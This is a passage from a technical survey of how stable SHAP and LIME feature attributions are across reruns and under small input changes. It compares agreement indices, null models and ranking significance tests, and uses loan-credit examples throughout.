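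In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) sample coalitions by leverage score, which measures how much a single data point can influence a regression. In KernelSHAP's regression, the leverage score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so every coalition size gets the same total probability. With 20 features, 11% of draws contain 1 or 19 features, compared with 30% under KernelSHAP's weights. Musco and Witter prove that on the order of $d\log d$ coalitions are enough for an accurate fit. The guarantee on the attributions is weaker when a linear function fits the coalition scores badly, and the attributions still depend on the random draw.

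Another option is to draw each coalition at most once. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) does this and provides bootstrap estimates of the remaining noise. Its accuracy was similar to that of the improved KernelSHAP in shapr, an R package, so its main advantage is easier error estimation. A penalty or a limit on the number of features can also stabilize a regression that has too few coalitions. But according to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), this can change how the regression divides the credit, in which case it no longer estimates the ordinary Shapley values. The SHAP library's default limit of ten features has this drawback.

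TreeSHAP, an algorithm for trees and tree ensembles, adds up each leaf's contribution exactly, without sampling coalitions. It can do this because a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, usually far fewer than the table contains. TreeSHAP is fast and gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, but it works only for trees, and users still have to choose a replacement rule. One rule uses background rows, so drawing new rows changes the result. The other uses the number of training rows that went down each branch, which removes that noise but changes the quantity being calculated. For boosted trees, TreeSHAP explains log-odds by default rather than probabilities.

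### Fixing the seed

The most common remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes the software repeat the same draws. This helps with audits because someone else can reproduce an explanation exactly, but it doesn't bring the attributions closer to their target values. In the two-feature example with 100 background rows, a fixed seed has a 31% chance of ranking the features in the wrong order, and if it does, every rerun repeats the mistake.

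A fixed seed can also distort many people's explanations at once. If a bank uses the same 100 background rows for all its applicants, an unrepresentative sample distorts all their explanations in related ways, and averaging over applicants doesn't remove the distortion. Someone could also choose a seed to get the explanation they want. In the example, a person who tried five seeds would have an 85% chance of finding at least one that ranked $x_2$ first.

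A consistency test has to vary the seed even if the bank fixes it in everyday use, because otherwise the explainer passes automatically. The tester should also check that the seed controls every random draw. Hwang and colleagues report that the coalition seed had no effect when KernelSHAP sampled coalitions.

### Replacing the background with cluster centres

Cluster centres make reruns agree better because they summarise the whole table and change little between runs. Using them is harmless for a linear score. In the two-feature example, a single centre at (0.5, 0.5) gives exactly 0.15 and 0.14.

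Replacing background rows with averaged centres causes errors when the score is not linear, because the score of an average row differs from the average score. Suppose a tree gives a score of 0.2 when debt is below 0.4 and 0.6 when it is above, and the applicant's debt is 1. If half the population has a debt of 0 and half has a debt of 1, the average score is 0.4, so the correct attribution for debt is 0.2. A single centre at 0.5 scores 0.6, the same as the applicant, so debt gets an attribution of 0 in every run. Hwang and colleagues rounded each centre to the nearest observed value, but here debt would get an attribution of 0.4 if the centre were rounded down and 0 if it were rounded up. With random background rows, the attribution would vary more between runs but would average 0.2.

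### Retraining the classifier

Retraining the classifier also changes explanations, and drawing more samples can't remove this variation because each classifier has its own values for the explainer to estimate. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but had different top-ranked genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models.

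Researchers often try a grid of such settings, average the explanations and report the top features. Bensmail simulated this and found that the resulting list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the list from the most similar single model. Which model was most similar depended mainly on where the researcher centred the grid (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports based on a conventional grid.

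The study concerns lists of important genes rather than explanations of single predictions, but averaging over retrained models causes the same problem when explaining a loan refusal. The averaged explanation can describe none of the models, including the one that refused the loan. Averaging repeated runs of the explainer on one classifier avoids this problem because it brings the attributions closer to that classifier's target values.

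## Measuring agreement between repeated runs

To find out how much the random draws matter for one applicant, a tester explains the same row several times with different seeds and compares the results. The comparison can use the attributions, their ranking or just the top few features, and the choice can decide whether the runs seem to agree. Take three runs on one applicant:

| | Debt | Missed payments | Income | Loan size | Age |
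|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Run 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Run 3 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Debt always comes first and age last, while the other three features take turns in the middle.

### Comparing the sizes of attributions

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of each feature's attribution over $R$ runs:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl(\phi_j^{(r)}-\bar\phi_j\bigr)^2}.$$

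The standard deviation across runs is 0.01 for all five features here, or one percentage point if the score is a probability. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with five runs, 24% with ten and 10% with 50.

The distance between two attribution vectors combines all the features in one number:

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_j(\phi_j-\phi'_j)^2}.$$

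The Euclidean distance between two runs' attribution vectors averages 0.031 over the three pairs of runs, about 9% of the length of the average attribution vector, so the runs seem to agree well. The average squared distance always equals $2\sum_j s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the sample standard deviation of feature $j$'s attribution across runs. It therefore gives no information beyond the standard deviations, does not show which features vary, and tends to grow with the number of features.

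### Comparing rankings and short lists

An applicant who gets only the top three reasons would get a different list from each run. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists of $k$ features:

$$J=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}.$$

Any two of these runs share two of the four features they name between them, so $J=0.5$.

Spearman's correlation compares whole rankings. For $n$ features with no tied ranks, it is $\rho=1-6\sum_j d_j^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages this correlation over all pairs of repeated LIME runs. In the example, the correlation is 0.7 for every pair.

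Kendall's $W$ handles all the runs at once. If $R_j$ is the sum of feature $j$'s ranks over $m$ runs and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_j(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

The rank sums are 3, 9, 9, 9 and 15, which gives $W=0.8$. Zhao and colleagues used $W$ to compare BayLIME with LIME. Because $W$ can't distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different attributions, they added a measure that weights the variation in each feature's rank by its importance. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, so it contains the same information as $W$.

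Both measures treat every position alike. With ten features, swapping the top two lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.988, and so does swapping the bottom two. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top. Hwang and colleagues define it for $d$ features as

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common. With ten features, swapping the top two lowers RBO from 1 to 0.90, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.995.

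All these measures need a rule for handling negative attributions. Ranking by magnitude suits a list of the most important features, but it treats attributions of 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next as equal, even though they indicate opposite effects on the prediction. Reporting how often two runs give a feature the same sign helps to show such reversals.

### Correcting for chance

Random rankings also agree to some extent. For the example with five features and three runs, the averages are:

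| Measure | The three runs | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.70 | 0 |
| Kendall's $W$ | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| RBO | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The top-three lists overlap hardly more than random lists would. For $m$ runs, the expected value of Kendall's $W$ by chance is $1/m$, so a $W$ of 0.5 is good evidence of agreement between ten runs, where chance gives 0.1, but no evidence of agreement between two, where chance gives 0.5.

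The chance value of the Jaccard similarity depends on the number of features. For random top-three lists it averages 0.09 with 20 features, 0.20 with ten and 0.625 with four, because two lists of three out of four features must share at least two. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. Two random lists of $k$ out of $n$ features share $k^2/n$ on average, so if the actual lists share $r$, the corrected index is

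$$I_C=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}.$$

Kuncheva's consistency index measures the overlap between two feature lists of equal length, corrected for the overlap expected by chance. It is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. If two top-three lists share two features, the index is 0.52 when the dataset has ten features, 0.17 when it has five and −0.33 when it has four. The Jaccard similarity is 0.5 in all three cases because it doesn't account for the total number of features.

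The correction also helps when comparing lists of different lengths. In Kuncheva's simulation with random sequences, the uncorrected Jaccard similarity rose steadily with list length, so a tester could raise the score just by naming more features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of this kind in the literature. None met all of the paper's five requirements, one of which is correction for chance. They warn that so much choice may lead researchers to pick the measure that makes their method look most stable.

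### Visani's two indices

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) of Visani and colleagues were designed for LIME. VSI checks whether repeated runs select the same features:

1. Run LIME $m$ times on the same row, keeping $p$ features each time.
2. For each pair of runs, count the features they share and divide by $p$.
3. Average over all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs and express the result as a percentage.

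Visani and colleagues tested this on a boosted-tree model of credit risk, trained on loan applications from several Italian institutions. The model had 20 features, of which LIME kept seven, and they ran LIME ten times for each setting. If the seven features were chosen at random, the expected VSI would be 7/20, or 35%, so a VSI of 80% corresponds to a chance-corrected value of $(0.80-0.35)/(1-0.35)=0.69$.

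VSI depends only on how often each feature is selected. Nogueira and colleagues prove a formula for the average overlap, which for lists of fixed length $p$ gives

$$\text{VSI}=1-\frac1p\sum_j\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j),$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of runs that select feature $j$. Suppose ten runs always select the same five features, while four others compete for the last two places and each get in half the time. VSI is then 84%. The selection frequencies are more useful to a reader than that figure, because they show which five features are reliable.

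The chance value matters most when explanations are long. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) uses VSI to compare LIME, SHAP and a new method on 22 datasets of business and hospital event logs. For a neural network on one of these datasets, LIME scored 0.83 and the new method 0.80. But LIME's explanations covered 89% of the events in a case on average, and random lists of that length would overlap by roughly 0.89. The new method's explanations covered 9%, so its score of 0.80 is far above the roughly 0.09 expected by chance. For this type of network, LIME had a higher VSI than the new method on five of the 22 datasets, and on four of those five its explanations covered at least three quarters of the case.

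### Why a high CSI can be misleading

CSI asks whether the runs that select a feature give it similar coefficients:

1. For each feature, collect the coefficients from the runs that selected it.
2. Put a 95% confidence interval around each one: the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
3. Compute the share of pairs of intervals that overlap.
4. Average these shares over the features and express the result as a percentage.

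The standard errors come from the formula for weighted ridge regression. If $X$ holds LIME's artificial rows, $W$ their kernel weights and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)=\hat\sigma^2A^{-1}X^\top WX\,A^{-1},\qquad A=X^\top WX+\lambda I,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{\sum_i w_ie_i^2}{n-p},$$

where $e_i$ is the surrogate's error on row $i$, measured without the penalty. Visani and colleagues first considered an ordinary test for equal coefficients, but the penalty biases the coefficients by a different amount in each run, which breaks the test. They settled on overlapping intervals instead.

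CSI can rate noisier coefficients as more stable because their wider intervals overlap more easily. If two runs give debt coefficients of 0.10 and 0.14 with standard errors of 0.005, the intervals are 0.09 to 0.11 and 0.13 to 0.15, so CSI counts the pair as unstable. If another explainer gives 0.10 and −0.05 with standard errors of 0.05, the intervals overlap between 0.002 and 0.048. CSI counts this pair as stable, although debt raises the score in one run's explanation and lowers it in the other's.

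CSI does not depend on the amount of noise when the standard errors are correct and the runs share a target value. Two intervals fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than $2\times1.96=3.92$ standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. CSI is therefore about 99% whether LIME draws 5,000 artificial rows or 500.

The standard errors can also be too small. The formula assumes that distant rows have noisier scores, but the classifier's scores contain no noise, and the surrogate may fit nearby rows just as badly as distant ones. In the earlier case of ten features and a kernel width of 0.5, the 5,000 rows had an effective sample size of about 20. If the surrogate's errors were equally large near and far, the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about $\sqrt{5000/20}\approx16$, and only about one pair in seven would overlap. A low CSI would then be a useful warning,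 but it would be partly due to the wrong standard errors.

CSI also gives equal weight to a feature selected in two runs, which supplies one pair, and a feature selected in all ten, which supplies 45. The standard deviation of each coefficient avoids these problems and is easier to interpret. In the credit example, Visani and colleagues showed that both indices could reveal a badly chosen kernel width and penalty.

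### Repeated SHAP runs on four tables

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs on German Credit, Give Me Some Credit, and datasets on diabetes and census income. They trained five kinds of classifier and explained each test row five times, redrawing the 100 background rows each time, which gives ten pairs of runs per row. The table shows results for a transformer neural network explained by KernelSHAP with random backgrounds.

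| Data | Features | Vector distance above reference | Top-3 disagreement above reference | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 8 | 0% | 24% | Not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

The distance between explanations from repeated runs always seems small, but on Give Me Some Credit the leading feature often differed between two runs. Over all five runs, it changed at least once for 67.7% of borrowers. This percentage rises with the number of runs, so it can't be compared between studies that used five runs and studies that used 50.

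Increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced top-three disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. A method that picks 100 rows to represent the whole table lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%.

On Give Me Some Credit, k-means backgrounds gave explanations that differed from the full-background result for every classifier, as reported earlier for a decision tree. The average distance from the full-background result was 0.026 to 0.051, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows, and the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of the k-means comparisons. For the neural networks, part of the gap may come from differences in the model's output between separate sets of runs, but the decision tree's output did not differ in this way.

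Hwang and colleagues also compared confident predictions (probability at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit, several classifiers had less consistent rankings for confident predictions. This is probably because attributions can be small and close together when a score is near the average. Only 6.7% of these borrowers defaulted, so the ten attributions for a borrower with a score of 0.03 may sum to only about −0.04, and a tiny error can reorder them.

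The refused loan from the first section, where two runs had no top-three feature in common, was also a confident prediction, with a score of 0.94 for bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues give the results of its five runs:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
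| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

For this applicant, no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This is an extreme case, as the median applicant had three features that did. A table like this is more useful than any single index, because a loan officer can see that savings probably mattered and that the evidence for existing credit lines comes from one run.

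Agreement can be much lower on wider tables. On a heart arrhythmia table with 278 features, two KernelSHAP runs that each kept ten features shared about half of them. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons. The overlap between the lists of ten was still far above chance, since two random lists of that size would usually share no features.

### What the thresholds mean

The figures for disagreement "above reference" depend on two null models. For distances, Hwang and colleagues imagined explanations that divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, following a Dirichlet distribution. If feature $j$ receives $a_j$ of the total $T$ on average, and $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw follows these averages, the expected squared distance between two draws is

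$$\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(T^2-\sum_j a_j^2\Bigr).$$

They gave the top third of the features between 60% and 80% of the total, varied $\kappa$ as well, and took the lowest resulting distance as the threshold. For Give Me Some Credit, the threshold is about 0.125, more than ten times the typical distance between a random-background explanation and the full-background one. The threshold uses the same total of 0.4 for every row. If the absolute attributions for a borrower add up to only 0.05, two explanations can't be more than 0.1 apart, which is below the threshold even if they have nothing in common. We can therefore learn little about such borrowers from the 0% in the table. A better test would divide the distance by the length of the attribution vector.

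For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which generates random variations of one central ranking. Each pair of features ordered differently from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$, so a small $q$ keeps the rankings close to the central one. They tried $q$ values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and took the lowest average distance as the threshold. For the top three features on German Credit, the threshold is a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) of 0.298.

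Replacing just one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5. As Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement is therefore "above reference" whenever the two lists differ at all. The 49% is the share of comparisons in which the top three changed, not the share of explanations that were worse than chance. In the Mallows model with $q=0.3$, two top-three lists differ about 57% of the time, so the null model would exceed its own threshold more often than SHAP did.

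The leading features in the null model differ in about 46% of pairs, slightly more than the 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. This is hardly reassuring for borrowers, because a bank could not defend explanations whose main reason changed nearly half the time. The null model is lenient partly because Hwang and colleagues chose values of $q$ around 0.4 to match the variability they observed. A null model of completely random lists would be even more lenient. When lists are drawn from ten features, their average Jaccard distance is just under 0.80, so two lists would exceed it only if they shared one feature or none.

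Measured disagreement also depends on $k$. For the transformer on German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the top two features changed in 14% of comparisons and the top five in 46%. A null model shows what chance would produce, but how much disagreement is acceptable depends on how people will use the explanations. A bank that must state a main reason should look first at how often the top feature changes.

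### How far down the ranking is reliable

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compare the spread of each feature's attributions over many runs. They estimate a smooth probability density for each feature and measure how little two densities $p$ and $q$ overlap:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical densities and 1 for densities that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which the top $k$ features, ranked by average attribution, are all at least a threshold distance $l$ apart. Conti and colleagues set $l=0.9$.

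The threshold is easier to interpret for normal densities with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If the averages are $\Delta$ apart, then

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, and with independent errors a single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

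The definition compares the top $k$ features only with one another, so an explanation can be $k$-stable even when a new run could change which features are in the top $k$. In the three runs at the start of this section, missed payments, income and loan size have the same average attribution, 0.11, so a new run could put any of them second. The explanation is still 2-stable whichever of them counts as second, because debt is far ahead of all three.

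Conti and colleagues also describe a version for groups, which requires every feature in the group to be far enough from every feature outside it. In the example, this condition holds for debt alone and for the top four features, but not for the top two or three. They found a similar pattern with LIME on a table of customers who might leave a company. The top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of the rows, but the top four for only about 30%. The group version is better for anyone who shows users an unordered list.

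Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE and random attributions on four tables, running each explainer 50 times on each of 50 rows per table. With a random forest on a heart disease table, SHAP had the higher consistency score $k$ for 64% of the rows and LIME for 26%, and the rest were ties. On the diabetes table, SHAP's attributions hardly changed, so it scored higher on every row. That seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues, who found different leading features in 5.9% of comparisons on what appears to be the same diabetes data. The results most likely differ because Conti and colleagues kept one background dataset for all runs. With only eight features, KernelSHAP can cover every coalition, so nothing random would be left to vary between runs. A consistency score is hard to interpret unless the tester lists what they redrew for each run.

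Conti and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer would get the maximum $k$-stability if it always returned the same arbitrary numbers. They also show that two features with the same average can have a large distance if one varies much more than the other. With normal densities, the distance passes 0.9 when one standard deviation is about 12 times the other, even though either feature is equally likely to rank higher in any run.

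### Guarantees for rankings

Agreement indices describe how much explanations vary, but the recipient of a single explanation may want to know whether its ranking is right. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for this. They treat each attribution as an estimate with a normal error and test whether a feature that ranks higher in the run also has the higher target value. In the simplest case, where the runner-up is the closest rival, the top feature passes if

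$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}}\ge Z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. The cut-off is 1.96 for $\alpha=0.05$. The general version needs no further correction for the number of features, which makes it more powerful than methods that adjust for every possible pair.

The first procedure checks the order of the features. It tests the top feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a feature fails. If $K$ features pass, the order of the top $K$ is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The second procedure checks a list of fixed length by comparing every feature on it with every feature off it, ignoring the order within the list. Both work with signed or absolute attributions.

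The earlier score $0.30x_1+0.28x_2$ shows how demanding this is. The target values were 0.15 and 0.14, and with 100 background rows the standard errors were 0.015 and 0.014. The gap is then only about half a standard error on average, so a typical run fails the test. If two attributions are $g$ apart and have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ for a single sample, the number of samples needed is about

$$n'=\frac{(v_1+v_2)\,Z_{1-\alpha/2}^2}{g^2}.$$ Here it gives roughly 1,600 rows, and even then only about half of the runs would pass.

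Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 50 runs on each of 30 rows per dataset. They treated the most common ranking as correct. No row's error rate exceeded $\alpha$, and the highest at $\alpha=0.05$ was 4%. But a run that verifies nothing counts as error-free, so the share of verified rankings also matters. On German Credit at $\alpha=0.05$, the procedure could not verify even the top feature for over a quarter of the rows, and the median number of verified ranks was one.

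Drawing more samples and repeating an ordinary test until it passes raises the error rate, because each attempt is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a sequential test that stays valid however often the user checks it. StableSHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value from separate samples. When the estimates for two features are too close to separate, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using the formula above to set the sample size.

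StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP both kept the error rate within $\alpha$ wherever they finished. StableSHAP verified the order of the top five features on all five tables. In nine of ten combinations of table and error rate, SPRT-SHAP could not verify the order for every row, although it could verify which features were in the top five. A version for LIME was conservative, with error rates of at most 2% on four of the five tables, but on two tables it could not verify the top five for every row.

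The guarantee assumes unbiased, normal and independent errors with known variances. KernelSHAP uses the same samples for all features, so its errors are somewhat correlated, but this did not push the error rate above $\alpha$ in the experiments. As with Covert and Lee's confidence intervals, the guarantee covers variation from drawing new background rows only if the standard errors include that variation.

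## Testing stability under small changes to the input

An input stability test measures how much a row's attributions change when the row is changed slightly. For example, two loan applicants who differ by $10 of debt would expect almost the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons why the attributions should change little. First, an explanation meant to describe the area around a row should hold throughout that area. Second, a user can predict the classifier's behaviour nearby from a linear explanation only if the explanation stays roughly the same there.

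Some studies mix stability under small input changes with run-to-run consistency. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) define stability as similarity between explanations of "similar or identical instances", but they measure it by explaining each unchanged row ten times.

### The scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio near the row. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of attributions for row $x$, their local Lipschitz estimate is

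$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

They set $\varepsilon=0.1$ and searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimisation, which suits functions that are slow to compute. They allowed LIME and SHAP only 40 explanations per row. For the COMPAS table, which has categorical columns, they searched among about 600 real test rows instead. Using real rows avoids impossible combinations of values, but in a table with many columns a row may have no neighbour within $\varepsilon$.

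Yeh and colleagues drop the division, because the ratio can be infinite where an explanation jumps. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change within radius $r$, and Bhatt and colleagues add an average over neighbours:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|,\qquad \text{SENS}_{\text{avg}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|.$$

The maximum is at most $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio in the same region. Dividing every attribution by 100 would divide both sensitivities by 100, so Yeh and colleagues scale each explanation to length 1 first.

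Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes. Their relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) are

$$\text{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\epsilon_{\min}\right)},\qquad \text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

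where the inner divisions are feature by feature, $h$ is the classifier's output before its conversion to probabilities, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A third version, for neural networks, divides by the change in the network's internal representation. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. The maximum covers only neighbours with the same predicted class.

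In the earlier credit example, the Shapley values at $(1,1,1)$ are (0.30, 0.35, 0.15). If the applicant's income becomes slightly steadier, so that $c$ falls from 1 to 0.9, they become (0.30, 0.335, 0.135). With log-odds as $h$, this one neighbour gives:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | length of (0, 0.015, 0.015) | 0.021 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 0.021 / 0.1 | 0.21 |
| RIS | 0.109 / 0.1 | 1.09 |
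| ROS | 0.109 / 0.296 | 0.37 |

Dividing feature by feature gives tiny attributions a lot of influence. An attribution that moves from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change, while one that moves from 0.30 to 0.31 counts as 3%. The formula is also undefined when an attribution is exactly 0, which happens often with KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features. In the OpenXAI benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues divide by the length of the whole vector instead, which avoids this problem and lowers the RIS in the example to 0.76. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

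The sensitivities, the Lipschitz ratio and OpenXAI's version of RIS also depend on the units of the columns. A distance that adds dollars of income to a count of missed payments depends almost entirely on income, so the tester has to standardise the columns first. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that no value is universally good, and they only compare explainers with one another.

### Correct instability and worthless stability

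The tree from the section on cluster centres scores 0.2 when debt is below 0.4 and 0.6 when it is above. Half the population has a debt of 0 and half has a debt of 1. An applicant with a debt of 0.39 has a Shapley value of −0.2, and one with 0.41 has +0.2. Both values are exactly right, but the Lipschitz ratio is 20. For debts of 0.399 and 0.401, the ratio is 200.

Restricting the test to neighbours with the same predicted class removes this pair if the bank's cut-off is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7, because the tree then puts both applicants in the same class. ROS handles the jump better. It is about 1.1 for both pairs because the classifier's output jumps along with the explanation, while RIS rises from 39 to 399. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' argument that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does.

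But a classifier's behaviour can change while its output stays the same. If its score is the larger of two features, it gives 0.81 to both (0.81, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.81). Only the first feature affects the score at the first row, and only the second feature affects it at the second row, so the slopes switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1). ROS then divides a large, correct change in the explanation by a number close to zero.

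Theory also links the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the classifier. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves stability guarantees for several explainers, including SHAP, that depend on how likely the classifier is to be locally smooth. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, for a version of LIME that samples around the row with width $\sigma$, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most the classifier's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$. With a steepest slope of 0.5 and $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 2.5, and halving the width doubles it. A tester can therefore lower the score just by widening the neighbourhood, but this changes what LIME estimates.

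An explainer that gives every applicant the attributions (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has a sensitivity of 0. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a constant explanation is optimal by this measure but useless. A constant explanation is correct only in special cases, such as the slopes of a linear model, which *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses as its example of perfect stability.

Lowering an explanation's sensitivity doesn't always make it less accurate, though. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging explanations over nearby rows lowers sensitivity and, under certain conditions, infidelity. For the two-feature score at (0.81, 0.80), the slopes (1, 0) imply that the second feature has no effect, but raising it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.09. Averaging the slopes over a wide enough area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which halves the infidelity for changes of 0.1 in either direction to one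 feature at a time. For changes of 0.001, however, the original slopes are exact, so averaging introduces error. Sarpong and Commey therefore see the real conflict as between accuracy at the row and average accuracy across its neighbourhood.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) gives a reason not to choose an explainer by stability alone. It compared three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. LIME seemed the least robust, but its attributions were the closest to the correct ones by two of three measures.

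### Rerun noise divided by a tiny distance

LIME draws a new neighbourhood at every call, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes, so explanations of two slightly different rows would differ even if the rows were identical. Suppose two runs on the same row typically differ by 0.05. At an input distance of 0.01, the Lipschitz ratio is 5 before the change of input has had any effect. Independent noise and a real change combine like the sides of a right triangle, so if the real rate of change is 1, the typical ratios are:

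| Input distance | Noise alone | Noise and real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.00001 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Using a smaller distance is meant to make the test more local, but rerun noise then hides the real change in the explanation. Searching for the worst neighbour adds to the problem because noise gives the largest ratios at the smallest distances, so the search will tend to move towards the original row. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based methods, and some of that difference may be rerun noise.

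The OpenXAI results look like a clear case of it. Agarwal and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 to each row, drew 1,000 neighbours and kept 100 with the same predicted class. These are the logarithms of RIS for logistic regressions:

| Explainer | Random draws? | Synthetic data | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | No | 1.17 | −0.78 |
| Gradient | No | 2.49 | −0.01 |
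| Gradient × Input | No | 2.50 | 0.47 |
| LIME | Yes | 9.10 | 9.59 |
| SHAP | Yes | 9.35 | 10.01 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 9.69 | 8.87 |
| Random numbers | Yes | 11.58 | 12.84 |

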